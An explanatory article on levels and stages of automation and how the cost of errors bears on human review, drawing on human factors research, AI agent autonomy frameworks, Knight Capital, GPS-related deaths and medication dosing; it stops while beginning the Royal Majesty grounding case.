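# Levels of automation and the consequences of error: why high autonomy is risky when lives depend on the decision

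## What levels and stages of automation are

The *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003) of the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human formerly did the work. Machines seldom take over a whole task in one step. A computer can display data, interpret them, recommend something, or choose and act without anyone's agreement. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) sort these possibilities by level and by stage. The distinctions matter most where a wrong decision can injure or kill someone, because the dispute there is usually over how much of the choice a person should keep.

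An anaesthesiologist must choose a dose for a patient on the operating table. An air defence operator must decide, often very quickly, whether to shoot at an approaching aircraft. A computer could help a little by making the heart trace or the radar track easier to read. It could do much more by estimating how a dose will affect the patient's breathing or how likely the aircraft is to be hostile, by selecting the dose or the target, or by running the pump or firing the missile. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a framework to help designers choose which of these functions to automate, and how far. It starts from the observation that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them, and can even add work because they have to coordinate with the machine. The primary criteria for a design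 are therefore its effects on human performance. The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, which are the main argument against high automation where lives are at stake.

### The ten levels

The level of automation is how much of a decision the machine takes over. The standard scale comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles in jobs such as searching the sea floor and recovering objects. The operator supervises a machine that does part of the work by itself, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels for how large that part is. Parasuraman and his co-authors reprinted the scale in 2000. The first two columns below summarize it, and the third adds what happens if the person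 does not respond.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few options | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Nothing happens |
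| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

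An infusion pump is a bedside device that feeds a drug into a vein. At level 2, a program that calculates doses for the pump lists every dose the hospital's protocol allows. At level 3 it narrows the list to perhaps three, and at level 4 it shows a single dose, such as 4 milligrams. The doctor can reject that dose, but she now has to think of the alternatives herself. At these levels the program only displays doses. At level 5 it can also run the pump, but only after the doctor presses a button. At level 6 the pump shows 4 milligrams and a countdown, then delivers the drug unless someone stops it before the countdown ends. At level 7 the program delivers the drug and sends a message afterward.

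The levels are ranked in order, but the steps between them are far from equal in size. Very little changes on the screen between levels 5 and 6, which may show the same dose, the same pump and possibly the same button. But authority passes from the person to the machine at level 6, because the machine no longer needs approval and acts unless the person vetoes it. If a doctor has turned to another patient and doesn't respond, the machine withholds the drug at level 5 and gives it at level 6, although the doctor has made no decision in either case. The scale also doesn't specify how long the veto period lasts, and having ten seconds to respond is a rather different job from having ten minutes. From level 7 upward, the person can at most repair the effects of the action, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person finds out in time to try.

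Parasuraman and colleagues placed two aircraft systems on the scale. They put the ground proximity warning at level 4. It tells the pilot that the aircraft is too close to the terrain and recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot may ignore. They put automatic ground collision avoidance, a system for combat aircraft, at level 7 because it takes over the controls when the pilot fails to respond. Both systems guard against the same crash, but only the second can pull the aircraft up without the pilot. The level 7 placement is open to some argument. If the warning comes early enough for the pilot to react, the arrangement starts to resemble the veto period of level 6. A designer would learn more about what the pilot can still do from the number of seconds between warning and takeover than from the level.

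### The four stages

A level of automation alone does not show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four types of function, or stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. These roughly follow the order in which a person notices something, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out.

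Information acquisition is the gathering and sorting of data. A monitor that samples blood oxygen every second and a display that highlights abnormal readings both automate it. A display that hides the normal readings automates it further, because the person no longer sees what the machine has left out. Information analysis turns the data into an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast of the patient's blood pressure five minutes from now. Decision and action selection is choosing what to do in response. Action implementation is carrying out that choice, such as running a pump, moving a rudder or launching a missile.

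Information automation covers the first two stages, showing or interpreting data but leaving the choice to a person. The FAA includes filtering and transforming data, estimating confidence, and checking data integrity. Decision automation covers the choice itself, from recommending one option to selecting it without a person. The FAA standard calls systems at the lower end of this range, which narrow the alternatives to a few or suggest a preferred one, "decision aids", and it calls systems that execute actions with some autonomy "control automation".

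The ten levels are worded in terms of options and vetoes, so they fit the third stage best. At the other stages, a level is more loosely a position between fully manual and fully automatic. A system can have a different level at each stage, because the stages are separate functions and a designer can automate one without fixing the level of the others. Software may reach a diagnosis with no human help while a physician chooses the treatment unaided, or a physician's own diagnosis may trigger an automatic choice of treatment. An air defence system could identify and rank every aircraft in range and still leave both target selection and firing to its operator.

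Two simple systems, a hospital program for insulin and a navigation app in an ordinary car, can serve to illustrate all four stages.

| Stage | Insulin-dosing program | Navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: a sensor sends blood sugar readings without a nurse's help | High: position and traffic data arrive by themselves |
| Information analysis | High: the program forecasts blood sugar for the next few hours | High: the app estimates the travel time of each route |
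| Decision and action selection | Level 4: the program recommends one dose | Level 3 while the app shows three routes, level 4 once it recommends one |
| Action implementation | Manual: a nurse gives the injection | Manual: the driver steers |

The two profiles are almost the same, although one system concerns drugs and the other streets. Small changes would make them differ. If the hospital connects the program to a pump and has a nurse confirm each dose, the decision moves to level 5 and the last stage becomes automatic. If the hospital then stops requiring confirmation and the program reports each dose after giving it, the system is at level 7.

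The navigation app is a little harder to classify. When the driver misses a turn, the app calculates a new route and switches to it without asking, which looks like level 7. But the driver still steers and can ignore the new route, so the app has only made another suggestion about where the car goes. In a self-driving car, the same recalculation changes the car's path, and the system is at level 7 if it informs the passenger. Anyone who assigns a level has to specify which action it refers to.

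The level of automation can also change while the system is in use. The FAA describes adaptive automation as allocating tasks to the user or the machine in real time, as the demands of the situation change. For example, a dosing program might give a nurse only forecasts on a quiet night and recommend doses when the ward fills up.

Degree of automation combines level and stage in one ranking. Other things being equal, a higher level counts as more automation, and so does a later stage. An insulin program that recommends a dose therefore has a higher degree of automation than one that only forecasts blood sugar, and a lower degree than one that also runs the pump. The ranking doesn't show how far apart two systems are, and sometimes it can't order them at all. Suppose one hospital's program reaches a full diagnosis by itself and stops there, while another's does little of the diagnosis and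 then offers a short list of treatments. The first program has a higher level of automation but at an earlier stage, and there is no common unit for weighing level against stage. Critics also object to the ten-level scale as a design tool, partly because putting automation on a single line makes every gain in it look like a loss of human control.

### Authority and capability

The scale describes who decides, and neither level nor degree measures how good the machine is at its task. A simple timer that switches off a heater without asking or telling anyone is near the top of the scale. A program that outperforms every specialist in the hospital is at level 4 if it can only make suggestions. Autonomy is easily confused with ability, perhaps because more capable machines tend to get more freedom, and recent work on AI agents (software that uses AI models to take actions, such as browsing the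 web or running code) has had to distinguish them again.

Current schemes for such agents descend from the older one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated levels of automation back to the 1978 scale and the 2000 model, then adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

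To show that the level is a design choice, they describe the same agent at each level, with the same model, tools, computer and request. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the first level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. At the second, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. At the third, the agent plans and does most of the work, consulting the user along the way. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. The agent is no more capable at the third level than at the first. An agent can also be highly autonomous but have little ability. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator could process sums in the background all day without supervision, but it could do little else.

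The same level number means different things in different schemes. At level 4 of the 1978 scale the computer cannot act at all, while at level 4 of the newer scale the agent acts by itself and asks for approval only in certain risky situations.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) give every system two ratings. One covers what the agent can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation, and the other covers what the organisation allows it to do. They compare this with employment, where someone may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. The capability rating sets a ceiling on the permission rating but does not otherwise determine it. Their example is a data-engineering agent, already in use, that has a high capability rating but a lower permission rating because of the risk, the reversibility of its actions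 and the organisation's readiness.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on these benchmarks is evidence that the agent can do the task, but it doesn't show who makes the final choice.

### Errors and the people who check for them

A design that keeps a person involved usually relies on that person to notice when the machine is wrong. Suppose the insulin program recommends ten times the correct dose. The error cost is the harm that results if nobody corrects the wrong decision in time, in this case perhaps a coma or death. The miss rate is the share of the machine's errors that the person checking fails to stop. A nurse who lets through two of every ten wrong recommendations has a miss rate of 20 percent, however many correct ones she approves.

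Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alarm, without weighing contrary evidence. The nurse gives the tenfold dose because the program recommended it, or she disregards a patient's sweating and confusion because no alarm has sounded. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of automation that has usually been right. After months of sensible recommendations, the nurse barely looks at the screen. The two overlap a good deal, but researchers had typically treated them separately. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single model to explain them.

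The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over from automation after losing track of the situation or losing the skill to do the task. A doctor who has not followed the last hour of an operation may catch up by reading the chart if there is time, but one who has not worked out a dose by hand in five years cannot regain the skill that way. The problem most affects the human fallback, a person whom the designers expect to take over when the automation fails.

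Error trapping means requiring a deliberate human act before execution, so that someone can still catch a wrong decision. The approval button of level 5 is the clearest example, but the person pressing it can catch errors only in what they have checked, so experiments on monitoring matter to the choice of level. The veto period of level 6 is not error trapping in this sense, because the drug still goes in if nobody intervenes.

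## Why the cost of an error limits the level of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated the consequences of a wrong decision as a secondary criterion, but linked them closely to human performance. They were most concerned about serious errors in systems that rely on a person to step in when the machine fails.

### The argument from decision costs

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) defined the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by the probability of that error. Many routine decisions are strong candidates for high automation because little happens when they go wrong. Even if the automation fails completely and the operator has stopped following the task or forgotten how to do it, little further damage results. Involving people in every routine decision could even make a system less safe by distracting them from decisions that matter more. Sheridan and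 Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, make a similar point about home heating, which is so reliable, and does so little harm when it breaks down, that nobody gains by watching it.

Parasuraman and his co-authors treated high-risk decisions in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond as a separate case. Where there is time, as in much of anaesthesia, they still accepted that even level 10 could be justified if the designers never expect a person to take over. But if a person is the fallback, high automation tends to leave them complacent and out of the loop, and they then have to take over when the system fails, which is when awareness and practice matter most. The designer therefore has to show that the design will not cause these problems.

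Engineers cannot make a machine so reliable that nobody ever has to step in, because there will always be some conditions in which the automated decision is wrong. The paper attributes this to the "noisiness" of the real world: operating conditions vary in ways nobody planned for, other equipment and other people behave erratically, parts break, and predictions of the future are unreliable. A fully automatic system would have to handle faults its designers never foresaw as well as the ones they knew about.

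This shows that some errors will remain, but that alone does not justify limiting automation. People can also fail when something unforeseen happens, and a machine that is wrong once in a million decisions may still be the better choice. Defining risk as cost multiplied by probability also hides a difference that matters for rescue. A minor error that happens every week and a disaster that happens once in thirty years can have the same low risk, but the person who has to step in when the machine fails gets plenty of practice with the minor error and none with the disaster.

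A committee of the US National Research Council faced the same question for air traffic control. After much debate, it decided that gathering and analysing information could and should be highly automated, but that human controllers should make the decisions, with the help of certain decision aids (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*).

### The 2007 rule for lethality and safety

Seven years later, Raja Parasuraman, Michael Barnes and Keryl Cosenzo applied the argument to military robots in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007). They considered how soldiers could supervise several uninhabited vehicles at once, in extreme cases while moving and under fire. They recommended very high automation for acquiring and analysing information. For high-risk decisions involving lethality or safety, they recommended a moderate level of automation,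 at which the operator takes part in the steps leading up to the decision and makes the final choice. They attribute this advice to the 2000 paper, but their version is firmer, because the earlier paper let designers try to meet a burden of proof for using higher automation.

"Moderate" is not defined as a specific level. Inagaki puts the boundary of human authority between levels 5 and 6, which would make level 5 the ceiling. But even a level 5 system could satisfy only half of the rule if the operator sees one recommendation and an approval button and has no part in the earlier steps. The 2007 paper describes a fielded system close to this, THAAD, which the US Army uses to intercept ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high for information acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but low for action implementation. A person therefore still controls the firing, but only after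 the machine has done most of the deciding.

The rule also has an exception, which the paper words in two ways. The abstract exempts decision automation if "100 percent reliability can be assured", while the introduction requires very high reliability and adds that this is rare. No real system could meet the first condition. Some might meet the second, but a designer would have to know how high is high enough. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also give a reason to be cautious about the second condition. Users tend to rely more on an imperfect aid when it is more reliable, which makes them more likely to follow its occasional mistakes. Greater reliability may therefore reduce users' checking as well as the system's errors, and a designer would have to calculate which effect is larger.

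### When review is worth its cost

Let p be the machine's error rate, m the miss rate of the person who checks it, and C the error cost. The machine errs with probability p, the error gets past the reviewer with probability m, and it then does harm C. The expected harm of one decision is therefore

p × m × C

If p is the probability that the machine makes an error, C is the harm an uncaught error causes, and m is the share of errors that human review misses, then the expected harm with review is pmC. Without review, nobody can stop the machine's errors, so m is 1 and the expected harm is pC. Review therefore reduces the expected harm by p(1 − m)C.

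Review has costs as well. It takes staff time and causes delay, at a cost of k per decision. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, and some of these consist of overriding a machine that was right. If they do this to a share w of its correct outputs, and each wrong override does harm D, the expected harm is (1 − p)wD. Review pays when

p(1 − m)C > k + (1 − p)wD

Suppose a hospital program matches donated blood to patients and releases it for transfusion. A mismatch can kill, but a reviewer who wrongly overrides a correct release delays blood for someone who needs it. To weigh deaths against staff time, the hospital has to express both in one unit, usually money, uncomfortable as that is. Say a mismatch costs $5 million, a review costs $10 in staff time, and a wrong override costs $20,000. If reviewers wrongly override one correct release in 1,000, review costs about $30 per release, including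 the cost of those errors. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Situation | Machine error rate (p) | Miss rate (m) | Error cost (C) | Harm prevented per release | Does review pay at $30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | $5 million | $400 | Yes |
| Errors are less costly | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $4 | No |
| Reviewer barely looks | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | $5 million | $25 | No |
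| Machine is more reliable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | $5 million | $4 | No |

The table supports the 2000 argument up to a point. With everything else fixed, a higher error cost makes review more worthwhile, and in the starting case review breaks even at an error cost of $375,000. But a high error cost alone does not justify review. In the last two cases, a mismatch can still kill, but review is not worthwhile because the reviewer catches too few errors or there are hardly any to catch.

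Wrong overrides are easy to underestimate when errors are rare. In the starting case, out of every 10,000 releases, the reviewer stops an average of 0.8 bad ones and about ten good ones. More than nine in ten interventions are mistakes, but review is still worthwhile because a mismatch is counted as 250 times as bad as a wrong override. Automated alarms have the same problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that when hazards are rare, a designer can keep misses low only by accepting more false alarms, and operators may then begin to ignore the alarms. A reviewer whose objections are nearly always wrong could similarly become reluctant to object.

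### What a higher level changes

The level of automation affects how many errors reach execution and how quickly, but not how severe a given error is. A patient who receives mismatched blood is in the same danger whether a nurse chose the bag, approved it or never saw it. The miss rate is likely to be higher at level 6 than at level 5, because at level 6 mismatched blood also goes out when the reviewer is busy elsewhere. From level 7 upward the miss rate is 1, since nobody reviews a decision before execution. A low level does not guarantee safety either. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents and other failures, found that they had happened at different levels, and concluded that no one level ensures safety.

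Speed matters most when a fault repeats. Suppose the blood program develops a fault that makes every match wrong, and the hospital shuts it down as soon as a reviewer catches one. An average of 0.25 bad releases get through before the shutdown if the reviewer's miss rate is 20 percent, and 19 if it is 95 percent. These averages assume that each check is independent of the last, which is optimistic when the reviewer has already missed the problem once. With no review, the number depends on how fast the program works and how long it takes for patients to fall ill and somebody to connect the cases.

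Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million through a repeating software fault on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician installing new code failed to copy it to one of the program's eight servers. The old code still on that server no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending smaller orders to the market. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. A single surplus trade would have been a nuisance, but the SEC observed that without appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

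Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusual volume of positions building up. The monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not display the limits that Knight had set for each account. The controls the SEC found missing included some that a computer could have run, such as comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it, or blocking new orders once the firm had passed a capital limit. Nobody can approve 1,500 trades a second, but a person can set a limit in advance for a machine to enforce, which lowers the share of errors that reach the market.

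### An attempt to formalise the trade-off

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to illustrate a formula much like the one above. They write the expected loss of a decision as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the severity of the loss, and A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation. Srivastava and Sah prove that it equals the probability that someone or something executes the failed output, provided that executing it always does harm. The three terms then correspond to p, m and C. After adding the costs of automation and oversight, they derive a level of automation that minimises total cost, and this level falls as severity rises. This result is close to a mathematical version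 of the 2007 rule. The derivation requires the probability of harm to increase with automation along a suitably shaped curve, and they leave its actual shape to future research.

The worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3 percent of them, and each failure that goes through costs $50,000. If 85 percent of failures go through, the lender can expect to lose $1,275,000 a month. Human review that cuts the share to 15 percent lowers the expected loss to $225,000. If review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 better off. These inputs are invented, like the blood figures.

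The example assumes that only the system's errors cause harm, so wrong overrides cost nothing. The lender's system gets 970 applications right each month. If reviewers overrode 5 percent of those, at a cost of $20,000 each, the lender would lose another $970,000 and review would no longer pay. Those numbers may be too pessimistic for credit, but in medicine or air defence a wrong override can kill somebody, and a formula that leaves out wrong overrides will always make review look better than it is.

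They also assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, but acknowledge that this may be false. A firm might test a fully automatic system more rigorously because nobody will be checking it, or less rigorously, as they suggest may have happened at Knight. A highly automated system may also process more cases, and therefore more unusual ones.

A high miss rate alone doesn't support Srivastava and Sah's conclusion that when most failures get through, money should move from improving the model to improving oversight. They argue that reducing m, the middle term in the product p × m × C, then brings a higher return. But cutting m by one percentage point saves the same amount whether m starts at 90 percent or 20 percent, and a high m raises the value of cutting p, since more of the machine's errors do harm. Their conclusion also needs the premise that the first few controls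 added to an unsupervised system are cheap and effective, which is often plausible and was probably true at Knight.

Srivastava and Sah's treatment of Knight itself has a more basic flaw. They set the $440 million loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and infer that P(F) was about 0.98, or near-certain failure each time Knight deployed software. But their formula gives an average loss over many deployments, and they used the loss from a single deployment, which is famous because it went wrong. To estimate a failure rate, they would also need to know how many times Knight installed software without an accident, and they call for such data elsewhere in the paper.

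The inputs are also weak. The 0.9 is the automation level they assigned to Knight, and they reuse it as the probability that a failure does harm. The $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost. If that maximum were $1 billion, the inferred probability would drop from 0.98 to 0.49. If the maximum stayed at $500 million but the actual loss were the SEC's figure of $460 million, it would be 1.02, which is impossible for a probability. Their estimates of how much Knight would have benefited from better oversight or testing also start from 0.98, so those estimates are illustrations at best.

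### If person and machine face the same stakes

So far the comparison has been between a machine with a reviewer and the same machine without one. If the choice is between a machine and a person, someone could object that the cost of an error, C, does not affect which should decide. The expected harm is p × C for the machine alone and h × C for a person who works alone and errs at rate h. An error does the same harm whoever makes it, so C cancels and whichever errs less should decide. High stakes then make accuracy more important and may favour the machine. If every error is fatal, and the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions while the person errs three times, keeping the person in charge causes two more deaths per 1,000 decisions. The fact that lives are at stake is therefore not enough reason to give the decision to a person.

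The cancellation requires every error to cost the same, but most safety decisions can go wrong in at least two ways. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures, such as a fault in an engine. It uses each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Suppose that 1 percent of engines are faulty. The machine misses 1 percent of the faults and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the sound engines, while the person misses 10 percent of the faults and raises false alarms on 1 percent of the sound engines. The machine then does less expected harm only if a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. The cost of an error therefore affects who should decide, but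 in this case a higher cost of missing a fault favours the machine. Inagaki used expected losses in a similar way to analyse whether to abort a takeoff after an engine alert, and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority.

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows p well for rare and dangerous cases. If a program makes no errors in 1,000 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To support a claim of one error in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Intuition is a poor substitute for these tests because, according to Sheridan and Nadler, people tend to treat very small probabilities, such as one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, as if they were the same. If an error costs $5 million, the expected harm per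 decision is $50 at the first rate and 5 cents at the second, so review in the blood example would be worth its cost only at the first.

An average error rate can also hide where the errors occur. Suppose that one case in 100 is unusual, and that the machine errs on one in 10,000 ordinary cases but one in ten unusual ones. A person errs on two in 1,000 of both kinds. The machine's overall error rate is about 1.1 in 1,000, lower than the person's, but its error rate on unusual cases is fifty times higher. Passing only the unusual cases to the person would reduce the combined error rate to about 0.12 in 1,000, but somebody or something must first recognise them. People may also do badly on unusual cases because they have seen so few, so uncertainty about p is a reason to keep a person available only if that person is likely to do better than the machine on those cases.

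A thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas a thousand clinicians make different mistakes on different days. Even though the expected number of deaths might be the same, a thousand deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals and leave no time to prevent the rest after the first. However, engineers who find a shared fault can often repair every copy in a day, and nobody can correct a thousand clinicians that quickly. The risk of shared faults is therefore probably a better argument for automatic limits and gradual release than for human approval of each decision, although gradual release can miss a fault. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the SEC found that the server with the old code began sending the runaway orders only on August 1, when the first orders that used the new feature arrived.

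Finally, the options usually include having a person review the machine's decisions. A reviewer's value depends on how many of the machine's errors they catch, and someone who errs more often than the machine can still catch many of them. The machine that errs once in 1,000 decisions and the person who errs three times do better together than either alone if the person stops half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides fewer than one correct decision in 2,000. This assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and it ignores the reviewer's time. Review works best if the person knows something the machine does not. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wanted people to be able to override lethal systems partly because a commander's goals can change and friendly troops may be in danger. A reviewer who uses the same data and reasoning as the machine will tend to miss its errors.

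Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the person and the machine as two monitors of noisy, partly correlated channels. The pair's performance depended strongly on how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the threshold at which the machine raises an alarm. Sorkin and Woods found that the threshold that works best for the machine alone, which designers usually choose, is not the best one for the pair. A designer who has tested only the machine therefore knows p at best. The miss rate has to be measured in tests with the people who will do the checking, under their real workload.

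## How navigation errors and medication errors differ

The condition for when review is worthwhile uses a single number for the harm an error would cause, which a designer has to estimate. The sector gives an easy but rough estimate. Treating navigation as low-risk and medicine as high-risk is roughly right for ordinary streets and hospital wards, but a navigation error in 1995 contributed to a crash that killed 159 people, and many medication errors cause little or no harm.

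### A wrong route and a wrong dose at level 4

The navigation app and the insulin program described earlier can both run at level 4, where a person still steers the car or gives the injection. Suppose the app recommends the wrong street in a town, the insulin program recommends ten times the correct dose for a hospital patient, and the driver and the nurse both follow these recommendations.

| Property | Wrong route in a town | Tenfold insulin dose in a hospital |
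|---|---|---|
| Severity | A few minutes and a little fuel | Possibly coma, brain damage or death |
| Reversibility | Almost complete: the driver turns round | Partial: nobody can take the insulin back out, but glucose counteracts it if a nurse gives enough in time |
| How soon the error shows | Usually within minutes, from a street sign or a later arrival time | Often only when symptoms appear or someone tests the patient's blood |
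| Time left to correct it | No real deadline | Limited, and some of it has gone before anyone notices |
| Whether the person harmed can notice it | Usually: the driver is awake and watching the road | Often not: the patient may be asleep, sedated or confused |

The time left to correct an error is the time before the harm becomes permanent, minus the time before anybody notices. If an overdose of a drug that lowers blood sugar would do lasting damage after two hours and the first sign appears after 90 minutes, the nurse has half an hour. A glucose sensor that detected the drop after 20 minutes would give her an hour and 40 minutes to correct the same overdose. Patients can't be relied on to report the problem themselves, because low blood sugar causes confusion and eventually unconsciousness, which leaves them unable to call for help.

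Some errors are hard to notice because they concern preferences more than facts. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, points out that navigation apps rank routes mainly by distance and time, ignoring preferences such as scenery, and warns that clinical tools can have similar gaps. A driver can see that a route is dull and take another, but a patient whose treatment program put savings ahead of comfort may never find out that there was a choice.

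### What review is worth in each case

Suppose, for illustration, that both machines are wrong in 1 percent of decisions (p) and that a reviewer misses 60 percent of the errors (m). By the earlier formula, p(1 − m)C, review then prevents an average loss per decision of 0.4 percent of C, the cost of one error.

Suppose review prevents an error in 0.4 percent of turns and 0.4 percent of doses. If a wrong turn costs $5, review saves an average of $0.02 per turn, less than the $0.25 of somebody's time it takes to check the turn against a map. If a dosing error costs $50,000, review saves an average of $200 per dose, far more than the $2 the review costs. Review would break even if a wrong turn cost $62.50 or a dosing error cost $500.

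| Miss rate (m) | Review saves per turn | Break-even error cost, turn | Review saves per dose | Break-even error cost, dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.05 | $25 | $500 | $200 |
| 60% | $0.02 | $62.50 | $200 | $500 |
| 95% | $0.0025 | $500 | $25 | $4,000 |
| 99.6% | $0.0002 | $6,250 | $2 | $50,000 |

Reviewing a turn would not be worth 25 cents even if the reviewer caught every error, while reviewing doses is worth its cost unless the reviewer misses at least 99.6 percent of errors. These figures leave out the harm from wrong overrides. At a miss rate of 60 percent, if reviewers wrongly overrode one correct dose in 100, each wrong override would have to do $20,000 of harm before dose review stopped being worth its cost.

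A nurse's review can be worth its cost and still leave the system dangerous. If the nurse misses 60 percent of errors, the review reduces the expected harm per dose only from $500 to $300. A hospital with these numbers should want a better program or an automatic dose limit as well as the nurse's check.

The example also assumes that nobody corrects an error after review. If staff notice and reverse a share r of overdoses before they do harm, review saves only p(1 − m)(1 − r)C. With r at 90 percent, the saving falls from $200 to $20. At 99 percent it is $2, and review just breaks even. A potentially severe error can therefore need little checking beforehand if staff can reliably find and reverse it before it does harm.

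The $5 figure for a wrong turn has the opposite problem, because a low typical cost can hide a few disasters. If nearly every wrong turn costs $5 but a few are fatal, and each death is counted as $10 million, review would become worth its cost once about one wrong turn in 174,000 killed somebody. Drivers make far more turns than that, but nobody knows what share of wrong turns are fatal.

### When a wrong route does serious harm

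For *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) contacted police departments and national transport agencies but found no authoritative database of accidents linked to navigation devices. They therefore collected 158 English-language news stories, each about a different serious incident since 2010. Single-vehicle crashes were most common, followed by drivers getting stranded. An article on the study by the German technology site heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*, puts the number of deaths at 52. Missing information about the road, such as its surface or current condition, contributed to more than 24 percent of the incidents. The collection can't show how often a wrong route does serious harm, since harmless wrong turns don't make the news.

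Most of the harm from bad routing is probably delay. deCourville (2026) reported in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that a software fault sent drivers off course and caused days of traffic problems. People who don't use the app can suffer too. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes how navigation systems redirect Easter traffic from a congested motorway into nearby villages, where residents can no longer get through. The residents notice the error immediately but can't control the routes.

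A wrong turn can cost much more away from towns. In November 2023, Google Maps offered motorists returning from Las Vegas a shortcut along what was actually a dirt track in the Mojave Desert, as Pujol (2026) recounts in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff warned people about the app again in the summer of 2026. If a wrong turn costs $5,000, the 25-cent check in the worked example saves $20.

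Philip Paxson died in North Carolina in September 2022 when his truck went off a collapsed bridge. His family sued Google, saying that Google Maps directed him there on a dark, rainy night, nine years after the bridge washed away, and that there were no signs or barriers (SAN, *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*). According to the lawsuit, a local resident had told Google about the bridge in September 2020, and Google confirmed two months later that it was reviewing her report (Fortune, 2023). Google told a television station that it aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit (NewsNation, *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death*).

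Three people died in a similar accident near Bareilly, India, in November 2024. Police suspected that a navigation system had misled the driver onto an unfinished bridge, according to The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead*. Floods had swept away part of the bridge earlier that year, and NewsDrum's *UP* quotes a police officer saying that the system did not include the change. The accident happened at about ten in the morning, so daylight doesn't guarantee that a driver will see the danger in time.

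In both cases the driver was steering and could have refused the route, just as on an ordinary street. A turn toward a missing bridge may look the same on the screen as a turn that costs $5, so the error can stay hidden until the car reaches the edge, when it is too late to correct. A driverless car would have to detect the gap itself.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on June 10, 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official American investigation, found that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The crew had chosen the route correctly, but the ship's automated equipment supplied the wrong position and steered by it.

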